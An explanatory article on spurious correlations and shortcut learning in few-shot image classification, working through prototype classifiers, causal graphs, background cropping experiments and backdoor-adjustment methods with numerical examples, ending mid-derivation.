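# Spurious correlations and invariance in few-shot learning: does augmentation that separates causal from non-causal features improve generalisation?

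## Few-shot classification, causal features and distribution shift

In few-shot classification, a model must recognise a class from very few labelled examples, usually one or five. Suppose a model is given one labelled photograph each of a dog, a fox, a horse, a boat and a vase, and must sort new photographs into those five classes. The labelled dog stands on grass and the fox on snow, and the first new photograph shows a dog on snow. The labelled photographs do not establish whether "dog" refers to the animal or the grass, and a model that gives too much weight to the background will answer "fox".

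The link between dog and grass is a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a class and something that merely accompanies it, which may not hold in new data. A prediction rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut. Several methods try to break the link by cutting up training images and recombining them. *PatchMix Augmentation to Identify Causal Features in Few-shot Learning* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposed one such method specifically for few-shot learning and reported state-of-the-art accuracy on several standard benchmarks. It is harder to establish whether accuracy rises because the model has stopped relying on the grass, in large part because of how researchers build and score few-shot tasks.

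### The task and the prototype classifier

A few-shot model first trains on base classes, which have many labelled images, and must then classify images from novel classes that were not among them. One standard benchmark, miniImageNet, has 100 classes with 600 colour images each. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used 64 of those classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

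Few-shot methods are tested on many small tasks, also called episodes. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and a support set of K labelled images from each class. The query set contains other images from the same classes, with their labels hidden from the model. The dog-and-fox task above is a 5-way 1-shot task, and the dog on snow is a query. The usual score is accuracy on the queries, averaged over hundreds of tasks. Many methods also train on episodes, drawn from the base classes, because one-shot learning is much easier for a network trained on one-shot tasks, as Vinyals and colleagues argued in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016).

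The method of Snell and colleagues, ProtoNet, is simple enough to work through by hand. A neural network $f$ turns each image into a feature vector. The prototype of class $n$ is the average feature vector of its K support images:

$$c_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x \in S_n} f(x)$$

For a query $x$, the model measures the distance $d$ (normally squared Euclidean distance) from $f(x)$ to each prototype and converts the distances into probabilities:

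$$p(y=n \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(x), c_n))}{\sum_{m}\exp(-d(f(x), c_m))}$$

The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest prototype, which is the average feature vector of that class's labelled images. In a 1-shot task, the prototype is the feature vector of a single image, including features of its background. In 2017, this method reached 49.4% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks and 68.2% with five shots, compared with 20% for guessing.

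Suppose the feature vector has only two coordinates, the first for the animal and the second for the background. The network places the dog on grass at (1, 2) and the fox on snow at (0, 0), with the other three classes far away. The query, a dog on snow, lands at (1, 0). Its squared distance is 0² + 2² = 4 to the dog prototype and 1² + 0² = 1 to the fox prototype. The model therefore predicts "fox" with a probability of about 95%, although the animal coordinate matches the dog exactly. If the dog prototype's background coordinate shrinks from 2 to 0.5, its squared distance to the query falls to 0.25, and the model predicts "dog". In general, the prediction is wrong whenever the gap between the two backgrounds exceeds the gap between the two animals.

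The same failure appears in the weights. Snell and colleagues point out that with squared Euclidean distance the prototype classifier is linear, and class $n$ has the weight vector $2c_n$ and the constant $-c_n \cdot c_n$. The dog's weights are (2, 4), so grass has twice the weight of the animal.

More shots help only if the backgrounds vary, so five dogs on grass are no better than one. With four dogs on grass and one on snow, the background coordinate of the prototype drops to 1.6, the squared distance is 2.56, and the answer is still "fox". With two on grass and three on snow, the coordinate drops to 0.8 and the answer is right.

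### Causal graphs and the way a dataset links dog to grass

Xu and colleagues call the dog's shape and texture causal features, and call whatever belongs to the people around it non-causal. Grass falls on the non-causal side too. The vocabulary comes from structural causal models. Such a model is a graph of what causes what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write each variable as

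$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i)$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents" in the graph) and $U_i$ for independent noise. The point of the notation is that it can express an intervention. To intervene on a variable is, in the simplest case, to cut the arrows into it, fix its value by hand, and see what changes downstream.

Correlations alone cannot support that exercise. They use the old example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, the observations fit all three graphs, but importing storks would raise the birth rate only under the first. The corresponding exercise for the photograph is to change part of it and ask whether an annotator would still write "dog". They would if snow replaced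 the grass, but not if a fox replaced the dog.

Selection bias can explain why dogs and grass are correlated when neither causes the other. It works through a collider, which is a variable that two others both cause. Suppose there are 400 possible photographs in which animal and ground are unrelated: 100 each of dogs on grass, dogs on snow, foxes on grass and foxes on snow. People photograph their dogs in parks, and wildlife photographers like foxes in winter, so 80 of the dogs on grass and 80 of the foxes on snow enter the dataset, but only 20 from each of the other two groups. Among the 400 photographs, half of the dogs and half of the foxes are on grass, but in the dataset 80% of the dogs and only 20% of the foxes are. Entry into the dataset is the collider, because it depends on both the animal and the ground, and looking only at the photographs that entered creates the correlation.

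In epidemiology, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) treat selection into large health studies the same way in *Collider scope*. They argue that selection can distort associations too, whereas the common assumption is that it mainly distorts estimates of how frequent something is. The direction of the distortion depends on the selection rule. In the classic case, described in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, risk factors that are unrelated in the general population can show a negative association among hospital patients, the opposite direction from the dog example. Distortion arises when selection favours particular pairs of animal and background, so some selection rules cause none. If dogs were twice as likely to enter the dataset as foxes, and grass twice as likely as snow, with the two preferences simply multiplying, then dogs and foxes in the dataset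 would stand on grass equally often.

Xu and colleagues draw the training set as a collider of this kind, with arrows coming in from the class label and the non-causal features. This is a reasonable but probably incomplete picture of how image collections come about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, note that many such links occur naturally, as when cows graze on grassland. Better sampling would weaken links that sampling created but do much less about natural ones. Geirhos and colleagues also see no sign that larger datasets make shortcuts go away.

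### Invariance, and what held-out accuracy misses

Invariance is the property that a prediction or representation stays the same when non-causal features change. In the two-coordinate example it would mean a background coordinate of zero, so that a dog on grass and a dog on snow land on the same point. Real networks do not come with labelled coordinates, however, so Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, looked for a version that data could test. They assume that training data arrive in separate environments, for instance photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pastures, in the other 90%. The link between cow and pasture is strong in both places but it moves, and the movement gives it away. On their definition, a representation $\Phi$ supports an invariant predictor if a single classifier on top of it is the best possible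 one in every environment at once. For common loss functions this means that the expected label, given the representation, is the same everywhere:

$$E[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e)=h] = E[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'})=h] \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'$$

A small regression shows why ordinary training misses such a predictor. Let $X_1$ be a cause with variance σ², let $Y$ be $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and let $X_2$ be an effect of $Y$, equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever σ² is. Predicting it from both gives coefficients of 1/(σ²+1) for $X_1$ and σ²/(σ²+1) for $X_2$, which are 0.09 and 0.91 at σ² = 10. The fit that uses both is more accurate within that environment, so minimising error selects it, but it fails badly once the way $X_2$ arises changes.

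A predictor can be perfectly invariant and still useless, for example if it ignores its inputs. Training for invariance also doesn't guarantee it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, with a linear classifier on top, can miss the invariant predictor even with infinitely many training environments, and can do worse on new environments than ordinary training.

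Models are usually tested on randomly held-out data, but this cannot reveal a shortcut because the held-out data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned positions. At least three rules (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since moons were smaller) fit the original pictures equally well, and no number of additional pictures from the same source would distinguish them.

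Few-shot testing has the same weakness even though the test classes are new, because support and query images of a novel class normally come from one pool. Suppose a model that responds only to the background is tested on random 2-way 1-shot tasks of dog against fox, drawn from the earlier dataset in which 80% of dogs stand on grass and 80% of foxes on snow. In 64% of tasks the support images show the usual backgrounds, and the model gets 80% of queries right. In 32% both support images have the same background, and it can only guess. In the remaining 4% the backgrounds are swapped, and it gets 20% right. Overall it scores 68%, well above chance. If the queries come from a pool with the opposite pairing, the same model scores 32%. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, criticise standard few-shot tests for this reason, because random sampling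 carries the common correlations into the test tasks and so favours the classifiers that rely on them most.

### Three changes under one name

"Out of distribution" is the usual label for test data that differ from the training data. Few-shot papers use it for at least three kinds of difference.

| Change | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | The labels themselves | Training on dogs and foxes, testing on horses and boats |
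| New domain (cross-domain shift) | The dataset or the type of image | Training on miniImageNet photographs, testing on EuroSAT satellite images |
| New pairing (spurious-correlation shift) | Which contexts accompany which classes | Dogs on grass in the support set, dogs on snow in the query set |

Every few-shot test involves new classes by construction. The other two kinds of shift are easier to confuse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) separate them explicitly in *MetaCoCo*. They built their benchmark because existing cross-domain benchmarks treat whole datasets as domains and so do not isolate a change in pairing. As Zheng and colleagues observe, cross-domain tests usually change both the style of the images and the classes, so a drop or gain in accuracy has more than one possible explanation.

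Outside few-shot learning, a similar distinction is made between diversity shift and correlation shift. In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), diversity shift means that the test data come from a region of inputs that training never covered, and correlation shift means that spurious correlations in the training data change or reverse. *OoD-Bench* (2021) measured both in existing datasets and found that one kind of shift dominates in most of them. Most of the algorithms it tested did not do equally well on both kinds. Better accuracy on satellite images is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on spurious cues such as grass.

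### What "causal" usually means here

Most of this literature uses "causal" loosely. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts and coded how each one explained what was wrong with such a correlation. Only 12 papers (4%) gave a causal explanation, while 44% cited failure to generalise and 36% cited irrelevance to the task. These problems can occur separately. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable enough to use for prediction.

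Formal definitions also differ. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, defines a non-causal feature as one that often occurs with a class but neither causes the class to appear nor results from it. Zheng and colleagues require only that an attribute be present in some images of a class and absent from others. Taken literally, their definition would include a bird's wing if some photographs hide it, although they list wings among the features a classifier should use. The direction of causation is also unsettled. Xu and colleagues write that causal features influence the label, but the arrow in their graph runs from the label to the features.

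In practice, "causal" features are mostly those that belong to the object, and "non-causal" features are those in the rest of the picture. This distinction works well enough for a picture of a dog on a lawn. It also fits the advice in the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) to regard such methods as ways of exploiting some causal structure for robustness, with no guarantee of recovering a whole causal graph. But what counts as the object depends on the list of labels. Bell and Wang reproduce a photograph of a person posing with a catch. It comes from ImageNet, the large collection from which miniImageNet is drawn, and is labelled "tench", a kind of fish. ImageNet has no class for anglers, so the person is background, but the same person would become the object if that class were added.

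## How shortcuts enter a few-shot classifier

The dog on snow was classified as a fox because of one labelled photograph and the weight the network gives to the ground. The photograph may have been sampled by chance, but the network learned to weight the ground in earlier training. Researchers have traced shortcuts to chance patterns in the support set, contexts that appear with the base classes, and knowledge stored in a pretrained network. These explanations overlap, and the evidence for them is uneven.

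### Coincidence in the support set

Take two classes with K support images each, and an irrelevant yes/no attribute, say whether a fence is visible, that half of all images have regardless of class. The attribute separates the classes perfectly if all K images of one class have it and all K images of the other lack it. That happens with probability $2^{-2K}$, and the reverse arrangement is just as likely, so

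$$P(\text{perfect separation}) = 2 \cdot 2^{-2K} = 2^{1-2K}$$

Suppose a fence appears in half of all images, regardless of whether they show a dog or a fox. The chance that the fence perfectly separates the two classes in the training images is one half with one image per class (K = 1) and 1 in 512 with five (K = 5). If a network's features encode 1,000 independent attributes of this sort, about 500 of them separate dog from fox perfectly in a 1-shot task, and about 2 do so in a 5-shot task. On new images, a rule based on any of these attributes is right only half the time.

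A thousand attributes is a realistic order of magnitude. Zheng and colleagues ran an image-captioning model over the miniImageNet test images and extracted 1,111 distinct attributes from the nouns and adjectives in its descriptions, with about 190 in an average class. Real attributes are not independent, and most are rarer than the fence. For an attribute present in a share $p$ of images, the probability of perfect separation becomes $2p^K(1-p)^K$. At $p$ = 0.1, the expected number of perfect separators among 1,000 attributes is 180 with one shot and about 0.01 with five.

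These counts make the problem appear to shrink faster than it does, at least for a prototype classifier, which adds up differences over all coordinates rather than picking one. If each of the 1,000 attributes that half of all images have is a coordinate equal to 0 or 1, the coincidences add random noise to the difference between a dog query's squared distances to the two prototypes. This noise averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 22 with one shot and about 10 with five. For the classifier to get 95% of queries right, the animal itself must contribute a gap of about 37 with one shot and 17 with five. Going from one shot to five cuts the number of perfect separators by a factor of more than 250 but only roughly halves the noise.

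*A Study on Representation Transfer for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) offers some evidence that coincidences in the support set hurt accuracy. For example, a classifier trained on a few images might associate "sheep" with the sky. To counter this, the paper trains the final linear classifier on the support images plus 1,000 random images from the base classes, which serve as extra classes. Many of those images also contain sky, so a classifier that equates sky with sheep makes mistakes during training. At test time, it chooses only among the classes of the task. Accuracy improved clearly for most models in 1-shot tasks and less in 5-shot tasks, as expected if coincidences were the problem. However, extra negative examples might help a linear classifier for other reasons, and the paper did not check whether the classifier had stopped using the sky.

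Colour can be a shortcut in the same way as sky. *Learning from Adversarial Features for Few-Shot Classification* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that confidently labels a white dog a cat because the cats it learned from were white.

An unlucky support image can lower accuracy even when no single attribute is responsible. *Alleviating the Sample Selection Bias in Few-shot Learning* (2022) reports that accuracy in 1-shot tasks fell and became more variable as the support images lay closer to the task centroid, the average of all the class averages in a task. If two prototypes nearly coincide, a small change in either one rotates the boundary between them by a large angle, so whatever happens to differ between the two photographs determines the boundary's direction.

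Drawing more shots from the same pool reduces chance differences between the prototypes, but not the average difference caused by systematic bias. In the earlier dataset, 80% of dogs and 20% of foxes stand on grass. With grass coded as 1 and snow as 0, the ground coordinates of the two prototypes differ by 0.6 on average, whatever the number of shots. The standard deviation of this gap is 0.57 with one shot, 0.25 with five and 0.08 with fifty. For the fence, the average gap is zero, and the standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.32 to 0.10 over the same shot counts.

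Unlike a prototype, a classifier that learns its weights can learn to discount an unreliable feature. A few images of dogs on snow are enough for it to learn that grass is an unreliable cue and the animal a reliable one. The base classes have hundreds of images each, including many such counterexamples, so it is not obvious why a network trained on them should still rely on the background.

### Why training keeps a predictive background

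Two explanations for why classifiers use the background were already common before *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020). The object may not fully determine the label, so that the background adds real information, as the effect $X_2$ did in the regression above. Or the background may be easier to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues built tasks in which neither explanation applies, because the object fully determines the label through a simple linear rule and the background is only partly predictive. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way still used the background.

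Their analysis starts from the max-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its own class. Under some conditions, gradient descent on the usual loss approaches this classifier if it runs for long enough. Suppose that the object coordinate is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and that the background coordinate is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. With weight $w$ on the object and $s$ on the background, cows on grass require $w + s \ge 1$, and cows on sand require $w - s \ge 1$. The smallest solution is $w = 1$, $s = 0$, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background in this idealised example, even if only one cow in a thousand stands on sand.

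Real images differ in difficulty, and that changes the answer. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of images. They suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases, though they assume the growth without explaining it. If they are right, the many cows on grass will usually include harder cases than the few cows on sand.

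Let the hardest cow on grass have an object coordinate of 0.5 and the hardest cow on sand a coordinate of 2, with camels as the mirror image. A classifier that uses only the object needs a weight of $w = 2$. One that also uses the background needs only $w = 0.8$ on the object and $s = 0.6$ on the background. The hardest cow on grass then scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and the hardest cow on sand scores 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. This reduces the overall size of the weights, $\sqrt{w^2+s^2}$, from 2 to 1, so the max-margin classifier uses both. If a cow with an object coordinate of 0.5 later appears on sand, it scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and is classified as a camel, although the object coordinate alone would have classified every animal correctly.

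Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Let $r$ be the size of the object weights needed for the minority images alone (cows on sand, camels on grass), divided by the size needed for all images. For their class of tasks, with a background coordinate of ±1, they prove that

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the minority requires only 1% of the full weight, $s$ is at least 0.8. If the minority requires nearly all of the full weight, $s$ is close to zero. A few counterexamples therefore do little to remove the shortcut, because the classifier can easily fit a small minority while still relying on the background.

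The other cause, called a statistical skew, makes gradient descent slow to reduce its reliance on the background. Suppose that in the tidy world 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. All images start with about the same loss, so the first steps of gradient descent follow the average. The object weight moves in proportion to 1 and the background weight in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps correct this, but they shrink as the loss shrinks. The background's share of the score falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is training time, so going from a thousand units of time to a million only halves it. The decline is slower when the correlation is stronger.

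To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a cue that matched the label in one copy but not in the other. They then repeated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no new points, so it doesn't change the geometry of the data. On both digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the unbalanced set lost more accuracy when the cue changed than networks trained on the balanced set.

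The theorems cover linear classifiers in deliberately easy tasks, and the paper warns that deep networks on harder data will fail in additional ways. The paper also studies ordinary classification rather than few-shot learning, but base training is often ordinary classification, and neither mechanism depends on having few images.

### What happens when the background is cropped away

In few-shot testing, a preference for grass that helped with base classes may be useless or harmful with novel ones. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*. They took 100 images from each of 27 miniImageNet base classes and 40 from each of the 20 test classes, and cropped each image by hand to the smallest rectangle around its object. They trained on either originals or crops and tested on both, then added a "fusion" condition in which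 each training image was cropped half the time.

They compared ProtoNet, trained on episodes, with a cosine classifier, trained on all base classes at once like an ordinary classifier. The cosine classifier uses class averages only at test time. The table shows percentage accuracy on 5-way tasks.

| Model and training images | Original tests, 1-shot | Original tests, 5-shot | Cropped tests, 1-shot | Cropped tests, 5-shot |
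|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier, originals | 45.3 | 62.7 | 49.0 | 66.8 |
| Cosine classifier, crops | 44.8 | 60.9 | 52.2 | 68.7 |
| Cosine classifier, fusion | 46.0 | 62.9 | 51.9 | 69.0 |
| ProtoNet, originals | 40.6 | 52.7 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| ProtoNet, crops | 40.3 | 53.3 | 46.9 | 61.2 |
| ProtoNet, fusion | 45.3 | 59.2 | 50.7 | 65.0 |

Cropping the test images raised accuracy in every row, by 3.7 to 7.9 points. Earlier work had found that backgrounds help in ordinary classification, where training and test classes are the same, and Luo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the change of classes between training and testing. Cropping the training images also raised accuracy, by 1.9 to 4.4 points, as long as the test images were cropped too. On original test images, it made little difference or lowered accuracy slightly. Luo and colleagues conclude that the background serves as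 a shortcut in base training but does not carry over to novel classes.

The conclusion is plausible, but besides removing grass, cropping also enlarges the object, centres it and removes other objects. These changes would make a dog easier to recognise even for a model that does not use the background. The results for single classes also complicate the conclusion. With the cosine classifier, training on crops lowered scores on original test images by 12 points for malamutes and 10 for golden retrievers. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the absence of small objects in complex scenes from the training crops. But the malamute score also fell by 5.7 points on cropped test images, where that explanation does not apply.

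The fusion results are even harder to explain by shortcuts alone. ProtoNet scored 50.7% on cropped 1-shot tests after fusion training and 46.9% after training on crops alone, so putting backgrounds back into half of the training images improved recognition of objects without backgrounds. Luo and colleagues speculate that the background adds useful noise to the optimisation, but leave the question open. Greater variety in a training set of 2,700 images may explain much of the gain, and any method that recombines images also adds variety.

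### Finding the object without labels

Cropping a large dataset by hand is impractical, so Luo and colleagues built COSOC, which looks for the object automatically. The part used in training starts with contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match two altered crops of the same image among thousands of crops from other images. They found that features learned this way work unusually well on isolated objects. On the full miniImageNet, a contrastive network scored slightly lower than the cosine classifier on the original 1-shot tests (61.1% against 62.7%) but higher on cropped ones (70.1% against 66.7%).

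The method then works class by class:

1. Take 30 random crops of each image and compute their features.
2. Group the features of all crops from the class into clusters.
3. Discard any cluster that appears in fewer than half of the images, on the assumption that it is background.
4. Score each crop by its closeness to the nearest remaining cluster, and keep the best three per image.

During training, a crop replaces the original with probability equal to the best crop's score. If the three crops score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, the original appears 20% of the time and the crops appear 32%, 24% and 24% of the time.

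The half of the method that runs at test time takes seven crops of each image and searches for content that the support images of a class share. It compares that content with crops of the query and gives the earliest and closest matches the most weight. With one shot, each class has only one support image, so the method compares that image's crops directly with the query's.

On miniImageNet, the full method raised the cosine classifier's accuracy from 62.7% to 69.3% with one shot and from 80.2% to 85.2% with five. In the one-shot case, the object-seeking training (including a start from the contrastive network) added 2.4 points, plain averaging over seven crops of each test image added 2.2, and the matching step added the last 2.1. Hand-made crops at test time still did better, at 72.7% with the same averaging.

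The rule for discarding clusters treats whatever most images of a class share as the object. It discards a man who walks the dog in only a few photographs, which is an advantage over methods that pick the most eye-catching region and might select him. The rule's weakness is that it would also keep a background most of the images share, such as grass if 80% of the dogs stand on it. The method should therefore work best when backgrounds vary and worst when there is a strong spurious correlation, but accuracy on miniImageNet cannot show which condition was more common in that dataset.

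### Pretrained knowledge as a confounder

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Interventional Few-Shot Learning*, attribute shortcuts to the pretrained network as a whole. They noticed that a stronger network scores higher on average but can do worse on queries that look unlike the support images of their own class. In their example, the support images in a 5-shot task show lions mostly on green grass and African hunting dogs mostly on yellow grass, and the model classifies a lion on yellow grass as a dog. They argue that a stronger network makes this mistake worse because its features for grass and colour, which it has seen many times, are more robust than its features for lions, which are new to it.

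Their causal graph has four variables. $D$ is the pretrained knowledge, meaning both the dataset and the network that came out of it. $X$ is the feature vector of an image, $C$ is the same image expressed in terms of what the network already knows (as a mixture of base classes, for instance), and $Y$ is the prediction. The arrows are

$$D \to X, \quad D \to C, \quad X \to C, \quad X \to Y, \quad C \to Y$$

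$D$ affects the features $X$ directly and the prediction $Y$ through $C$, so it is a confounder. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that creates a correlation between them beyond any effect of one on the other. In the earlier collider example, the correlation came instead from selecting on a common effect. The path from $X$ back to $D$ and through $C$ to $Y$ is called a backdoor path.

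The standard way to close it is backdoor adjustment. Split the confounder into strata $d$, predict within each stratum, and average with fixed weights:

$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_d P(Y \mid X=x, D=d, C=g(x,d))\,P(D=d)$$

The notation $do(X=x)$ denotes an intervention on the features, and $g$ computes $C$ from the image and the stratum. The derivation in the appendix to *Interventional Few-Shot Learning* has two steps. First, intervening on the features cannot change what the network learned beforehand, so the weights are $P(D=d)$ instead of the $P(D=d \mid X=x)$ used in ordinary prediction. Second, holding $D$ fixed closes the backdoor path, so the remaining association between features and prediction counts as causal.

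Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two strata, knowledge about grass and knowledge about shape. For the lion on yellow grass, the grass stratum gives "lion" a probability of 0.2 and the shape stratum gives it 0.9. If the photograph is mostly grass, the ordinary weights might be 0.9 and 0.1, which give "lion" a combined probability of 0.27. Equal weights raise this to 0.55, and the answer changes to "lion".

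Yue and colleagues also explain why the problem should be worse with few shots, even though the same graph describes learning from many. On miniImageNet, a 5-way classifier reaches 95% accuracy with 550 images per class and 79% with five. Their argument uses an instrumental variable, which affects $X$ and has no other link to $Y$, like a lottery that assigns patients to a treatment. With many images, they argue, the identity of the sampled image plays this role, because its features are no longer enough to identify it. With one image per class, the features trivially identify the image, so its identity can't serve as an instrument. The argument is loose, since they concede in the appendix that in nonlinear models an instrument only puts bounds on the causal effect. It also doesn't account for systematic bias, because if every lion is pictured on green grass, 550 images leave the same ambiguity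 as five.

### How the adjustment works in practice

The formula needs strata, and a pretrained network does not come with any. Yue and colleagues offer three substitutes.

The feature-wise version cuts the feature vector into equal blocks. A network with 512 features and eight blocks has 64 features in each. A classifier makes a prediction from each block, ignoring features that are nearly zero for the image, and the method averages the predictions with equal weights:

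$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(Y \mid [x]_{c_i})$$

where $[x]_{c_i}$ contains the active features in block $i$.

The class-wise version uses the $m$ base classes as strata. For each base class $a_i$ it multiplies the class's average feature vector $\bar{x}_i$ by the probability that the image belongs to that class, and attaches the result to the image's own features. Running the classifier once per base class would be slow, so the method averages the attachments first and predicts once:

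$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) \approx P\Big(Y \,\Big|\, x \oplus \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid x)\,\bar{x}_i\Big)$$

Here ⊕ means joining two vectors end to end. Averaging the inputs inside the classifier is an approximation, because the average of the probabilities generally differs from the probability at the average input. The third version appends the class averages and then applies the split into blocks.

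It is unclear how far this method is backdoor adjustment. The formula averages over different values of $D$, but each experiment uses one pretrained network, so $D$ has a single value and the strata are only parts of it. In practice, the feature-wise version is an ensemble of classifiers on separate groups of features, and the class-wise version gives the classifier additional inputs computed from the image. Both could help without removing any confounding. If every group of features contains some information about grass, averaging over the groups will not remove it.

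Luo and colleagues later objected that the adjustment is a black box that does not show which piece of prior knowledge is harmful. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023) rejects backdoor adjustment for this purpose because pretraining datasets are often too large to access and stratify. This is less of a problem for miniImageNet, which has 64 base classes, than for networks that someone else trained on undisclosed data.

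### What the original experiments found

Yue and colleagues added the combined version to nine few-shot methods and tested them on miniImageNet and tieredImageNet, a larger benchmark with 608 classes that keeps related classes on the same side of the split. Average accuracy rose for every method. For the three simplest, which train or compute only a final classifier on fixed features, the mean gain was 3.6 points with one shot and 1.2 with five. On miniImageNet, the nearest-average classifier had the largest 1-shot gain, from 55.9% to 62.3% with the smaller of two networks. A method that also uses the unlabelled queries had the best overall result on that benchmark, 73.5% with one shot and 83.2% with five, which was a record at the time. When models trained on miniImageNet classified bird species, the average gain was 1.9 points.

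Yue and colleagues read the larger 1-shot gains as confirmation that fewer images mean more confounding, but three of the nine methods gained more with five shots than with one. MAML, which learns a starting point for quick fine-tuning, did so on both datasets and with both networks. On miniImageNet with the smaller network, for example, it gained 5.5 points with five shots and 2.8 with one. Averaged over the four combinations of dataset and network, LEO, which generates the weights of the final classifier, gained 2.1 points with five shots and 1.8 with one, and MTL, which rescales the layers of the pretrained network, gained 2.3 with five shots and 1.7 with one.

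They also measured localisation, which few papers of the period did. For each image, they used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions with most influence on a prediction, and scored how well the strongest regions fell within a box around the object. If the method works by making the network rely on the lion rather than the grass, this score should rise along with accuracy. With the smaller network and one shot on miniImageNet, accuracy rose by 1.6 to 6.4 points across the nine methods, and the localisation score rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points. The nearest-average classifier gained 6.4 points in accuracy, but its localisation score only moved from 26.7% to 26.8%, well within the margin of error. The same classifier's localisation score rose more on tieredImageNet with the larger network, from 22.0% to 26.5%. Heat maps are imprecise, but in the miniImageNet case at least, most of the improvement in accuracy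 seems to have come from something other than greater reliance on the object.

Yue and colleagues also sorted queries by difficulty, meaning how much they differed from their own class's support images, and the method helped at every level. This too suggests that the method improves the classifier generally, since a remedy for misleading context should help most where context misleads. With SIB, the method behind the record result, the stronger network did better even on hard queries, so the original paradox does not hold in every case. Yue and colleagues guess that training on many random episodes is itself a kind of intervention, but they leave the idea for later work.

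### Where to intervene

If a shortcut comes from a coincidence in the support set, the natural remedy is to change that set. More labelled images help if their contexts vary, and so do the auxiliary base images that taught the classifier not to equate sky with sheep. Base training happens before anyone chooses the support images, so it can't correct for a particular photograph of a dog. It can only make the features less sensitive to background in general, which reduces the effect of an unlucky choice.

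Bias from the base classes must be corrected while the network is still learning its features. Experiments with COSOC suggest that correcting it at test time is a poor substitute. COSOC's matching step searches for the shared object, which works only if the features can tell objects apart. Without the object-seeking training, this step reached 81.5% in 5-shot tasks, less than the 82.7% that the cosine classifier got by simply averaging over seven crops.

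When a pretrained network cannot be retrained, only the classifier can be adjusted. This is the practical argument for the approach of Yue and colleagues, and it does not depend on their causal argument. On miniImageNet, their "pretrained knowledge" comes from the same base classes as the background bias that Luo and colleagues studied, so the two papers partly describe the same problem but differ in where they try to fix it.

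Methods that cut and recombine base images belong in base training, and they share its main difficulty, which is that the novel classes are not known in advance. *Rethinking Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) points out that a label describes only part of most images, so training teaches a network to ignore the rest, including things a later task may need. *From Channel Bias to Feature Redundancy* (2023) found that more than 85% of feature dimensions were among the most important in at least one task, even though every task came from a single dataset of aircraft. There may be no fixed set of features that is safe to suppress. One of miniImageNet's test classes is "bookshop", where the whole room is the object. On this class, the cosine classifier trained on crops did slightly worse than the one trained on full images, whether the test images were cropped or full.

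## What mixing images does to a spurious correlation

Whether recombining images weakens the link between class and context depends on which images a method pairs and how it labels the result. We can compare the methods on a hypothetical training set with equal numbers of dogs and boats, where 90% of the dogs are on grass and 10% on water, while 90% of the boats are on water and 10% on grass.

Let the label $y$ be +1 for a dog and −1 for a boat, and let the context $b$ be +1 for grass and −1 for water. Their covariance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and since each has a variance of 1, this is also their correlation. The model sees the context clearly but the object less so: its object coordinate is $o = y$ plus normal noise of variance 1. The best linear least-squares predictor has a weight $w$ on the object and $s$ on the context that satisfy

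$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w \\ s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

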